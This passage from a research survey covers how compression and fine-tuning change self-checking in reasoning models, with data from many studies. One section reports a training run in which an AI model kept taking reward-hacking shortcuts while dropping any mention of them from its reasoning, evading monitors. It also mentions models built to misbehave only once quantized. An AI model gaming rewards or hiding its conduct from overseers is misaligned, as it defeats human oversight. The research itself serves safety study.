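Zeroing individual weights can do similar damage, but how much depends heavily on the sample text used to guide the pruning. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, removed half the weights from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SparseGPT. When the sample was ordinary web text, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.6% to 74.4%, and the test took 135 minutes instead of 23 because the pruned model wrote much more.

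The researchers suspected that web text poorly represented what a reasoning model does, since most of what such a model processes is its own reasoning. They had the original model solve problems and added the transcripts to the sample. The pruned model then scored 90.0%, and the test took 35 minutes. With only 20% of the weights removed, even the model pruned using web text alone scored 90.2%.

Two models can therefore be missing the same share of their weights and reason very differently. Lucas and colleagues measured accuracy and running time but not self-checking, so it isn't clear whether the better sample preserves self-checking in particular or reasoning in general.

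### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the usual rule. With *b* bits per weight, the spacing of the grid is

*s* = (max − min) / (2^*b* − 1),

where max and min are the largest and smallest weights in a group, often of 128. Suppose a group runs from −0.35 to 0.35. With 8 bits there are 256 grid points about 0.003 apart, and rounding barely moves anything. With 4 bits there are 16 points, 0.047 apart. With 3 bits there are only eight, 0.1 apart, so a weight can move by as much as 0.05.

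Better quantization methods limit the harm from rounding. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate. AWQ finds the weights that matter most on sample text and rescales them so that rounding distorts them less.

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) applied these methods, and one that also quantizes the model's intermediate results, to five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The smallest and largest models show the range of the effect.

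| Model | Precision | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 transcript (tokens) | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Original (16-bit) | 85.6% | 5,156 | 24.4% |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 83.0% | 6,321 | 17.8% |
| | 3-bit, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,813 | 8.9% |
| | 3-bit, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,444 | 4.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Original (16-bit) | 97.2% | 4,494 | 76.7% |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 97.4% | 4,486 | 75.6% |
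| | 3-bit, GPTQ | 96.8% | 4,902 | 64.4% |
| | 3-bit, AWQ | 96.0% | 4,612 | 60.0% |

At 3 bits, the small model quantized with AWQ lost almost half its accuracy on MATH-500, and its transcripts became four and a half times as long. The large model's accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500 but fell 12 to 17 points on AIME. As with layer pruning, most of the damage showed up only on the harder test.

### Right answers found and then abandoned

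The longer transcripts might mean that the quantized model had trouble finding the answer. To check, Lotfi and colleagues sorted the 1.5-billion-weight model's failures on MATH-500 by cause. They labelled some by hand and used GPT-5 to label the rest, after refining its instructions until its labels matched theirs more than 95% of the time.

In one category of failures, the model reaches the right answer but doesn't commit to it. A typical problem is to write the largest eight-digit base-2 number in base 10. The original model computes 255 and stops. The 3-bit model also computes 255, but then goes through several other readings of "eight-digit" and never finishes.

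The original model failed on 72 of the 500 problems, and in 19 of those it had abandoned a right answer. The 3-bit AWQ version failed on 265 and had abandoned a right answer in 139. The number of abandoned right answers rose less with 3-bit GPTQ, from 19 to 39.

A model can abandon a right answer only if it has found one, so it helps to measure abandonment as a share of the problems on which the model reached the right answer at some point. The original model reached it on 447 problems (428 it answered correctly and 19 on which it abandoned the right answer), so it abandoned 4%. The 3-bit model reached the right answer on somewhat fewer problems, 374, but abandoned it on 37% of them.

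This roughly corresponds to a rise in *fb*, defined earlier as the share of right answers that checking turns into wrong ones. The match isn't exact, because the right answer may not have been the model's first and because the category includes two kinds of failure. In one, the model rejects a right answer, which is clearly a bad check. In the other, it never stops, which may not be a checking failure.

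Abandoned answers account for 120 of the 193 additional failures, or 62%. Meta AI's *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a web summary of the study, reports that arithmetic and logical errors stayed roughly flat. If so, most of the other 73 failures must belong to the remaining category, which includes badly formatted answers and invented conditions.

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Among problems that a full-precision model solved but its quantized version failed, a larger share of the errors came from choosing the wrong method or getting the arithmetic wrong. But the study labels only the first error in each solution, so it misses any failed check that comes after an earlier mistake. This makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

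### Where the two models disagree

Lotfi and colleagues then looked for the points in a transcript at which quantization changes the model's behaviour. Two transcripts soon drift apart, so they gave the original and 3-bit models the same text and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the next token. Their measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

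where *p* is the original model's probability for token *v*, *q* is the quantized model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

For each token, the researchers averaged this disagreement over every position where the quantized model had chosen that token. The average was highest for words such as "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "verify", and lowest for mathematical symbols and formatting. Disagreement also tended to increase with the original model's uncertainty about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

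A change in a token's score matters more when the model is uncertain about what comes next. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose quantization raises the logit of "wait" by 0.5. If "wait" had a 30% chance of coming next, it now has about 41%, but if it had a 0.1% chance, it now has less than 0.2%. In the middle of a multiplication, the next digit is nearly certain, so the same increase has almost no effect. A long transcript also contains many uncertain points between steps, where several continuations are plausible. Hesitation words were two to four times more likely to be among the top 20 candidates at these points.

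On this account, the quantized model may doubt its answer simply because rounding has made the word "wait" more likely, without having found anything suspicious. It would then be using the language of checking without detecting errors, as in hollow checking. The analysis is only suggestive, because it compares how often the models start to doubt, not whether they doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

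### Suppressing the doubts

If the extra doubts are mostly noise, suppressing them should help. Lotfi and colleagues listed 50 hesitation tokens and subtracted a fixed amount λ from each token's score at every step. Setting λ = 1 reduces the odds of "wait" against any unlisted token to 37% of their original value.

For the small model with 3-bit AWQ weights, the best setting raised MATH-500 accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2% and cut the average transcript from 23,400 tokens to 12,900. Failures in which the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it fell from 139 to 58. Other failures rose from 126 to 136, so the accuracy gain came entirely from the model abandoning fewer right answers.

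The researchers also tried other lists of 50 tokens on the same model and averaged the results over six kinds of quantization and five benchmarks. Penalizing random tokens made almost no difference. Penalizing the mathematical tokens on which the two models agreed most closely lengthened transcripts by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Raising the scores of the hesitation words instead of penalizing them lengthened transcripts by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%.

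So the additional doubts did more harm than good. If they had mainly caught errors, the model should have got worse without them. But this is a net result, so the penalty may still have removed some useful checks. The penalty also shortened the original models' transcripts and raised their average accuracy, which suggests that those models already had too many doubts. Part of that gain comes from reporting the best of eight penalty strengths. Meta AI presents the penalty as a way to test the explanation, not as a recommended way to run a model.

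Bao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RATIO*, refined the idea by choosing the tokens and the size of each penalty separately for each model. With the same small model at 3-bit AWQ, their version raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 30.9% to 40.7%, compared with 37.8% for the shared penalty, and halved transcript length. They started from token statistics but also read the surrounding text, because statistics alone may not distinguish wasted deliberation from useful verification, a problem that also affects evaluators who count the word "wait".

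### Two opposite signs of damage

The pruned and quantized models' transcripts would look very different to a monitor. After layer pruning, distinct checks nearly vanished from s1.1-7B's transcripts. Fine-tuning brought them back but did not restore the model's accuracy. After 3-bit quantization, the small DeepSeek model's transcripts contained more hesitation than before. An alarm triggered by rare checking language could catch the pruned model before fine-tuning but not afterwards, and by the same measure the quantized model would seem unusually careful.

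A model can therefore be damaged without checking its work less, and if checking falls and then returns, that is not a sign of repair. A sharp rise in checking may be as worrying as a fall, particularly if the transcripts also get longer and accuracy drops.

Later work complicates the second pattern. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion at a time. On 40 MATH-500 problems, a nominally 2-bit version wrote 32.2 hesitation words per 1,000 tokens, compared with 15.5 for the original, and its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 50%. The number of failures that involved an abandoned right answer stayed at nine, but their share fell from 69% to 45% because total failures rose from 13 to 20. Forty problems are too few to overturn the earlier finding, and the 2-bit version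 used 7.23 bits per weight once its lookup tables are included. But the result suggests that more hesitation doesn't always mean more abandoned answers.

The same researchers tested a version that really was close to 2 bits on a larger set of 262 problems of the same difficulty. Its accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 72.1% for the original, and 54% of its transcripts hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. Penalizing hesitation words raised its accuracy to 52.7% at best, while penalizing the repetition of any token raised it to 63.4%, so plain repetition was probably a bigger problem than hesitation. Both penalties also helped the original model, which had room to benefit from shorter transcripts because 27% of its own hit the limit.

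Layer-pruned models respond differently. In tests by Wang and colleagues, even a moderate repetition penalty lowered the AIME accuracy of Qwen3-8B with one layer removed from 47.8% to 36.7%. The loops look alike in the transcripts, but in the layer-pruned model they seem to be more of a symptom than a cause.

### Milder compression and newer models

Most of these results come from compression more severe than developers normally use. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion weights and found that 8-bit quantization, and 4-bit quantization of the weights alone, usually lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. At 3 bits, larger losses became a risk. Models that kept their accuracy did not write longer transcripts. Lotfi and colleagues found similar results at 4 bits, except that their smallest model lost 6.6 points on AIME.

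Tests of newer models and formats give similar results. Recent hardware supports FP8 and NVFP4, which store numbers in 8 and 4 bits, with the representable values spaced more closely near zero. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares FP8 versions with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks, including AIME 2026. The 32-billion-weight model averaged 89.6% in FP8 and 89.5% in 16-bit. The 375-billion-weight model scored within 0.7 points of its original on every benchmark. The smallest model, with 7 billion weights, lost 1.2 points on average, mostly on AIME and a programming test.

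Quantizing to 4 bits carries a little more risk. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with its 4-bit NVFP4 version. The compressed model scored 1.3 points lower on MMLU and 3.8 points lower on grade-school mathematics. The comparison covers only one pair of models and 200 questions per test, but it supports the sensible rule that a small loss on a knowledge test isn't enough reason to approve a 4-bit model for mathematics or code.

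Quantization can change how a model reasons even when its score barely changes. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared transcript lengths as well as answers. Quantizing a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its average on six reasoning benchmarks only from 74.8% to 74.7%, but made its transcripts 19% longer. Quantizing a 4-billion-parameter model to 4 bits by the same method lowered its score by 0.9 points and made its transcripts 12% longer. The quantized models took more steps and repeated themselves more, often going back over earlier reasoning without improving it.

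This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding on length. The studies used different models, and Lian and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, which may encourage repetition. The extra length has at least two possible explanations, and both could produce the same final score. The model may be making more mistakes and correcting them, which would mean that its self-checking works, or it may be rechecking steps that were already correct.

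The largest K2-Horizon model scores 95.1% on AIME 2026 in FP8. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a large loss of self-checking would barely change a score that high. The evidence that mild quantization is harmless is therefore good for final answers but much weaker for self-checking.

### The missing measurement

These compression experiments count checks, hesitation words, loops, tokens and abandoned answers. None of them measures the detection rate before and after compression, because they don't record how many wrong answers or steps each version of the model flagged as wrong.

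Measuring how often a model catches its own errors is not difficult in principle. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tests unaltered chat models by having each one answer a question, judge its answer and then try again. On 3,500 trivia questions, Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 49.6% of its wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, flagged only 30.8%.

Qwen looks like the better checker, but it was also readier to flag right answers. A standard way to correct for this is to calculate

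sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*),

where *d* and *f* are again the detection and false-alarm rates, and *z* converts each into a position on the bell curve. The result is 1.63 for Qwen and 1.67 for Gemma, so they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The published figures imply false-alarm rates of about 5% for Qwen and 1.5% for Gemma.

The correction would matter even more for a quantized model. A model that flagged every answer as wrong would have a detection rate of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. The small DeepSeek model abandoned 37% of the right answers it found, so its detection rate could easily have risen after quantization while its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones got worse.

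A fair experiment would give the original and compressed models the same right and wrong solutions. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 45%, it would need about 170 wrong solutions per model if each model judged a separate sample. The experiment should also include error injection, because judging a prepared solution isn't quite the same as catching a slip while working. Probes, which read correctness from a model's internal activations, could help show whether a quantized model's activations still reflect errors that it no longer reports. The compressed model has to be tested at the precision people will use, since someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

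## Before-and-after experiments with fine-tuning and distillation

Unlike pruning and quantization, which damage a model by approximating it, fine-tuning and distillation change a model by training it on new text. Several experiments suggest that supervised training can teach a model to write self-checks without teaching it to find errors, although only some measured whether the model caught errors.

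### Why the wording is easier to learn

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which adds up over the tokens of each example:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The sum counts every token equally. In "Wait, let me verify that. Yes, that is correct", nearly all the tokens are easy to predict once the model has seen the pattern a few hundred times. The exception is the verdict, because predicting "correct" or "wrong" reliably means doing the check. But guessing it is easy, since most checks in reasoning transcripts are confirmatory.

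Suppose 95% of the checks in the training text end in "correct". A model that always gives "correct" a 95% chance, regardless of the working, has an average loss of 0.2 at that token. A model that actually checks the working could reduce that loss to zero. But if a 5,000-token transcript contains ten checks, this lowers the average loss per token by only 0.0004, so training pushes the model only very weakly toward learning to check.

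Another problem is that the model trains on text it didn't write. It learns to predict each token from the example so far, and trainers usually keep only examples that reach the right answer. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model writes the training transcripts itself and earns a reward when the final answer is right. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is how a model can learn when a correction is worth making. Over thousands of attempts, it earns the reward when it fixes a slip but not when it carries on regardless.

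### Correct sums and wrong verdicts

Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, found a model producing empty verdicts of this kind. Patel fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on program-generated transcripts for nine types of puzzle. In the hardest type, symbols stand for digits, and the solver has to work out which digits and operations fit a few worked examples. The transcripts tested candidates one at a time, ending each test with a verdict to keep or drop the candidate.

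In one test, the fine-tuned model had to find a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, listed several other products, and then concluded that none matched. Patel audited 100 transcripts line by line and found that this kind of error was typical. In the most common type of elimination line, the arithmetic was right in all 390 cases, but the verdict followed from it in only 34.9% of them. In two other types, the verdict was right 16.5% and 51% of the time.

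The training loss fell to about 0.001 even though the model solved only 1% to 7% of new puzzles, so the loss did not reveal the failure. In the training text, a phrase like "none matches" always came after a line in which nothing matched, so the model could learn the phrase without learning when to use it.

This isn't quite hollow checking, because the verdicts were about candidates rather than the model's earlier mistakes, and the original model had solved none of 50 such puzzles, so it had no skill to lose. The puzzles are also unusual because they require a long search with dead ends. When Patel removed the search by revealing the key to the symbols, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%.

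The source of the training text seems to matter a lot. On another puzzle, about a hidden rule for strings of eight bits, fine-tuning on transcripts that Patel wrote by hand left the model at 5% or 6% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful transcripts raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8% over two rounds. Patel's explanation is that an author who already knows the answer can't write an honest search for it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that transcripts written with knowledge of the answer make worse training material. Filtering for right answers does little to fix this, because an author who knows the answer will nearly always reach it.

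### When the transcript disappears

Reasoning-trace collapse, the loss of reasoning transcripts after fine-tuning on answers without them, is much easier to see. Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights on chemistry questions whose answers included a short explanation but no reasoning transcript. They trained each model for three passes through the data and tested it every 100 steps on 256 questions each from chemistry, grade-school mathematics and programming.

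Their main measure is the valid-reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete, non-empty transcript. They compared marking the missing reasoning with an empty pair of reasoning markers and leaving the markers out. The final rates with each model's default format were as follows.

| Model | Valid reasoning, chemistry | Valid reasoning, grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
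| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | 45% |

Chemistry scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept improving, to between 50% and 57%, after their reasoning transcripts had disappeared.

In mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 80% overall but 98% on the responses that still had a valid transcript, which implies about 53% on the rest. So the model could still reason well when it wrote its reasoning out, but it did so less often. Some of the gap may also be because the responses without a transcript were to harder questions.

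The format of the training examples made a large difference. Llama-R1-8B lost all its chemistry transcripts when the examples left out the reasoning markers. When the examples included an empty pair of markers, it kept 71% of its chemistry transcripts and all its mathematics transcripts. Qwen3-8B did better in mathematics without the markers. The default format was the worse choice for three of the four models.

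Twist and colleagues' remedy, called loss masking, gives the tokens of the empty transcript zero weight in the loss, so training no longer rewards the model for writing nothing. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, this kept the valid-reasoning rate high in mathematics and programming with little change in scores. With masking, Llama-R1-8B kept 62% of its chemistry transcripts instead of none, but its mathematics accuracy fell.

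They also tried distillation, with GPT-5 mini writing the missing transcripts. This brought Llama-R1-8B close to 100% valid reasoning on every test. But Olmo-3-7B ended at 22% in mathematics, compared with the 69% it kept with masking, because it often left its reasoning unfinished even though it was trained on complete transcripts.

Masking prevents much of the visible failure, reasoning-trace collapse, but doesn't protect against the hidden one, hollow checking. The model's weights still change to fit the new answers, and the loss contains no term for whether a check catches an error. A small audit by Twist and colleagues found that the surviving transcripts were about as correct as before fine-tuning. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what happened when one of those transcripts contained a mistake.

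### Fewer backtracks and higher scores

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by applying each separately to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the same quantum field theory problems. For reinforcement learning, a program tested the model's final answers numerically. For supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on transcripts in which a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had reached the right result.

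The researchers then had each version attempt 80 problems 100 times and counted backtracks by searching for 13 patterns that match phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake". They excluded vaguer words such as "hmm" and read more than 400 transcripts to check the patterns.

| Version | Accuracy | Backtracks per transcript | When right | When wrong | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
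| Original | 39.4% | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 | 7,148 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.1% | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 7,136 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58.4% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 8,361 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut backtracking by 40%, although the transcripts got longer. Part of the drop reflects better answers, since all three versions backtracked less when they were right. If the fine-tuned model had kept the original rates for right and wrong attempts, its higher accuracy would have lowered the average to 20.6 backtracks. The remaining drop of 6.2, almost two thirds of the total, has some other cause.

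Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve. The table is consistent with that, but there is a simpler explanation. The retrained model solved harder problems than before, and hard problems probably need more backtracking, so the average amount of backtracking in right answers could have risen without any change in how the model treated a given problem.

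Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems less than reinforcement learning did, but this does not establish that it damaged self-checking. On problems from textbooks and lecture notes, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 14.4% after reinforcement learning but only to 10.1% after supervised fine-tuning. On problems from research papers, it rose from 19.1% to 25.0% and 19.5%, respectively. A reduced ability to catch mistakes might explain the smaller gains, but the model might also have learned the style of its training problems too closely.

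The phrase count can't show whether fine-tuning weakened the model's self-checking. The fine-tuned model may have made fewer mistakes, or corrected them using the larger model's phrases, which the 13 patterns could have missed.

Supervised training takes much less GPU time than reinforcement learning, which helps explain why distilled models are so common. Reinforcement learning took 640 GPU hours, while supervised fine-tuning took 5, plus 144 to generate the full set of transcripts.

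### What a student inherits

A student model can pick up its teacher's weakness from transcripts that contain no errors. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested how well 15 open models recover from a distraction. On problems that a model could solve, they cut off its transcript, inserted the opening of its own reasoning about a different problem, and let it continue.

Ordinary scores predicted recovery poorly. Recovery was tested on problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score in mathematics, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of cases. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% in mathematics and recovered in 98.4% of cases.

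Li and Goyal then fine-tuned two small Qwen models on correct transcripts from AM-Thinking-32B, and other copies of the same models on correct transcripts from QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The students scored about the same on MATH-500, but those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's transcripts recovered significantly less often, as their teacher did. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15.3% to 28.9% and closed the gap, while their benchmark scores rose by 5.4% to 7.6%.

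This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models from different companies, because the students shared their starting models and differed in their teachers. It shows that distillation can leave two students with the same score but very different abilities to recover when their reasoning goes wrong. Li and Goyal suggest that supervised training gives a model only examples of good reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failures, but they don't test this explanation.

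Recovering from a distraction also differs from catching a mistake. Many models seem to have lost track of which problem they were solving. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original transcript, which usually restates the question, 13 of the 15 models recovered more than 83.5% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B stayed below 60%, so losing track of the problem probably doesn't fully explain its weakness.

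Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably tie a model's reasoning to its answers, either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the written reasoning affected the final answer. In a model without prior supervised training on expert transcripts, this measure fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. With a small amount of such training beforehand, it rose to between 0.18 and 0.28. More expert transcripts also made it easier to verify the answer from the reasoning alone. The drop makes sense if the reward depends only on the final answer, because such a reward can strengthen a check that changes the answer but doesn't directly favor keeping the written reasoning relevant. Developers therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning preserves self-checking and supervised fine-tuning destroys it.

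### Training on synthetic mistakes

If ordinary examples contain too few errors, some can be added. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tried this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In one example, the right step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The altered transcript gives 106,252, then "Ah! I made a mistake", then the right step. The loss left out the wrong step, so the model was trained to announce and correct an error but not to make one.

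One transcript in five contained between one and four such errors. For comparison, the researchers also trained a copy of each model only on clean transcripts. The copies trained on errors scored less than 5 points higher in multiplication. In Sudoku, two of the three scored about 10 points higher and the third scored no higher.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut transcripts off immediately after the first mistake and had the error-trained models continue them. Some of the mistakes were synthetic, and others were natural errors by the copies trained on clean transcripts. The Qwen model announced a mistake in 94% of Sudoku transcripts with synthetic errors and 8% of those with natural errors. For the Gemma model in multiplication, the rates were 83% and 20%, respectively.

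The Qwen model did better at detecting errors in multiplication but still had trouble repairing natural ones. It announced 100% of synthetic errors and corrected 99%. It announced 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, or about 51% of those it announced. In a quarter of the cases in which it failed to correct a natural error, it announced the error, wrote the same wrong step again and continued with the wrong number.

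This is closer to hollow checking than a drop in backtracking phrases is, because the model announces an error but doesn't fix it. However, the copies trained on clean transcripts couldn't correct errors either, so the training hadn't destroyed an existing ability. It had taught checks that were weak from the start, except on the kind of mistake in the training text. Wu and colleagues also didn't count announcements that followed a correct step, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

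The synthetic errors included most of the natural ones. The researchers generated 10,000 synthetic errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, and for 95% to 99% of the natural errors, depending on the model, at least one synthetic error contained exactly the same wrong step. The difference must lie in where the errors occur. A synthetic error can interrupt a sum that the model would otherwise get right, so redoing the sum fixes it. A natural error occurs where the sum is difficult for the model, so a second attempt is likely to go wrong in the same way. A high detection rate on synthetic errors may therefore overstate how well a model catches its own.

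Luo and colleagues describe the same mismatch in agents. In standard distillation, the teacher writes both the first solution and the check that follows, so the student sees only checks of the teacher's work. Luo and colleagues propose that the student write the first solution and a stronger teacher then verify and repair it. The student then trains on checks of the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

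### Training without the checks

One study seems to suggest that small models do better without examples of checking in their training data. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split about 17,000 training transcripts into reasoning steps and connecting phrases, and to identify which steps depended on which. They then removed verification from the transcripts and fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on what remained. They trained another set of models on the full transcripts.

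The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems.

| Model | Full transcripts | Some verification steps removed | All verification steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.7% | 53.6–57.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.0% | 57.3–59.0% | 63.0% |

Removing the core reasoning steps instead cut average accuracy to 38.1% and 41.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that small models struggle to benefit from wordy verification and learn more from more concise examples. If so, a developer could have a legitimate reason to remove checks from training data.

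The gains are less solid than they look from the averages. For the Llama model, 3.0 points of the 5.2-point average gain came from one competition set of 40 problems, on which it solved six more. Its accuracy also fell when the researchers removed only some of the verification steps, which is hard to explain if removing all of them helps.

More importantly, it isn't clear that the models stopped checking. Their transcripts were only 6% to 10% shorter than those of the models trained on full transcripts. Long and colleagues found that about a third of the steps in a reasoning transcript are often reflective, so removing the checks should have shortened the transcripts much more. The fine-tuning was light, just one pass through the data with LoRA, and both models had learned to check before it began. Zhao and colleagues didn't count the checks that remained.

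These benchmarks could probably have exposed a total loss of the ability to catch errors. According to the estimate from Kang and colleagues' figures, the small Qwen model corrects roughly 38% of its wrong first answers on MATH-500. If Zhao and colleagues' comparison model corrected the same share, it got about 72% right at first and reached its final score of 82.8% through corrections. After training without verification steps, the model scored 86.0%. If that training had removed all checking, the model's first-answer accuracy would have had to rise from about 72% to 86.0%, which seems a lot to gain from so little training.

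A partial loss of self-checking can't be ruled out, because Zhao and colleagues report only final answers, and better first answers could have hidden the loss. The AIME results don't help much, because even the unaltered Qwen model corrects very few of its errors there.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* gives a reason to expect hidden damage from deleting parts of transcripts. Suppose a transcript contains steps A and B, a wrong step C, a correction, and then D. If a filter deletes C and the correction, the model trains on a jump from B to D that wasn't in the original reasoning. Once the model is in use, a small error can grow because the training text contained no examples of recovering from one. The argument applies most clearly to corrective checks. Deleting a confirmatory check leaves a sequence that still makes sense, and since most checks are confirmatory, Zhao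 and colleagues may mainly have removed text that had little effect.

When they kept the verification steps but deleted connecting phrases such as "now I need to check", the two models' average accuracy fell to 31.8% and 30.4%. Both models still solved 28.3% of the AIME problems but only 2.5% of the easier competition set, which looks more like a fault in how the models presented their answers, or in the scoring, than a loss of reasoning. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the wording matters more than the checks.

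### A penalty on written reasoning

Training that acts directly on a model's wording can also make what the model writes diverge from what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case that Google discovered by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

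*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These measures don't change together. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Someone who tracked only the terms would have concluded the behaviour was disappearing.

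In Google's run, talk of shortcuts faded while the shortcuts continued, which shows that training pressure on the text of a transcript can break the link between wording and conduct. The run didn't measure self-checking, and hollow checking is the opposite case, where the phrases appear without the checks. A trainer could presumably produce it by rewarding checking language instead of penalizing talk of shortcuts. Google also had a comparison that most of the fine-tuning studies lack. In a similar run, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was excluded from the penalty's input, so the penalty, and not just further training, likely caused the change.

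## Deliberate removal of checking

Any loss of checking in the compression and fine-tuning experiments was a side effect of making a model smaller or teaching it something new. Researchers have also removed self-checking on purpose, but in ways that are easy to notice in the transcript. No published study appears to have deliberately produced a model with hollow checking.

### A model that plays Countdown

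In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled self-checking in a model trained for a single task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Following DeepSeek's training method, they rewarded the model for right answers and for putting its working in the required format.

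Training made the model's transcripts very uniform. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another. It writes "(not 28)" after calculating 40 + 14 + 20 = 74, and "(this works)" after calculating 40 × 14 / 20 = 28, then gives its answer. Because every check comes at a predictable place and ends in one of these two verdicts, the researchers could examine the model just before it wrote "this" or "not".

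They first trained a probe at each layer to distinguish solved cases from unsolved ones from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Beyond the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate.

They then looked for the parts of the model that push its activations towards "solved" or "unsolved". Each layer adds thousands of fixed vectors to the activations in varying amounts. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors that best matched the "solved" direction, which they called "valid", and the 50 that best matched the "unsolved" direction, which they called "invalid". Many of the "valid" vectors in the later layers make words such as "success" and "correct" more likely, while many of the "invalid" ones do the same for words such as "failed" and "not enough".

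These vectors are only part of the mechanism. Setting the "valid" vectors to zero in the second half of the model made it less certain, but "this" was still its most likely next word after a right answer. Removing the "invalid" vectors as well disrupted the check more, because inactive vectors still contribute a small negative amount, so inactive "invalid" vectors push the model slightly towards "valid".

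### Turning off three attention heads

To judge an attempt, the model has to compare its result with the target number in the question. Attention heads let it do this by bringing information from earlier words to the current one. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model reached a right answer. They ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "valid" vectors, then turned them off one after another. The check failed completely after they had turned off only three heads, all in the same layer.

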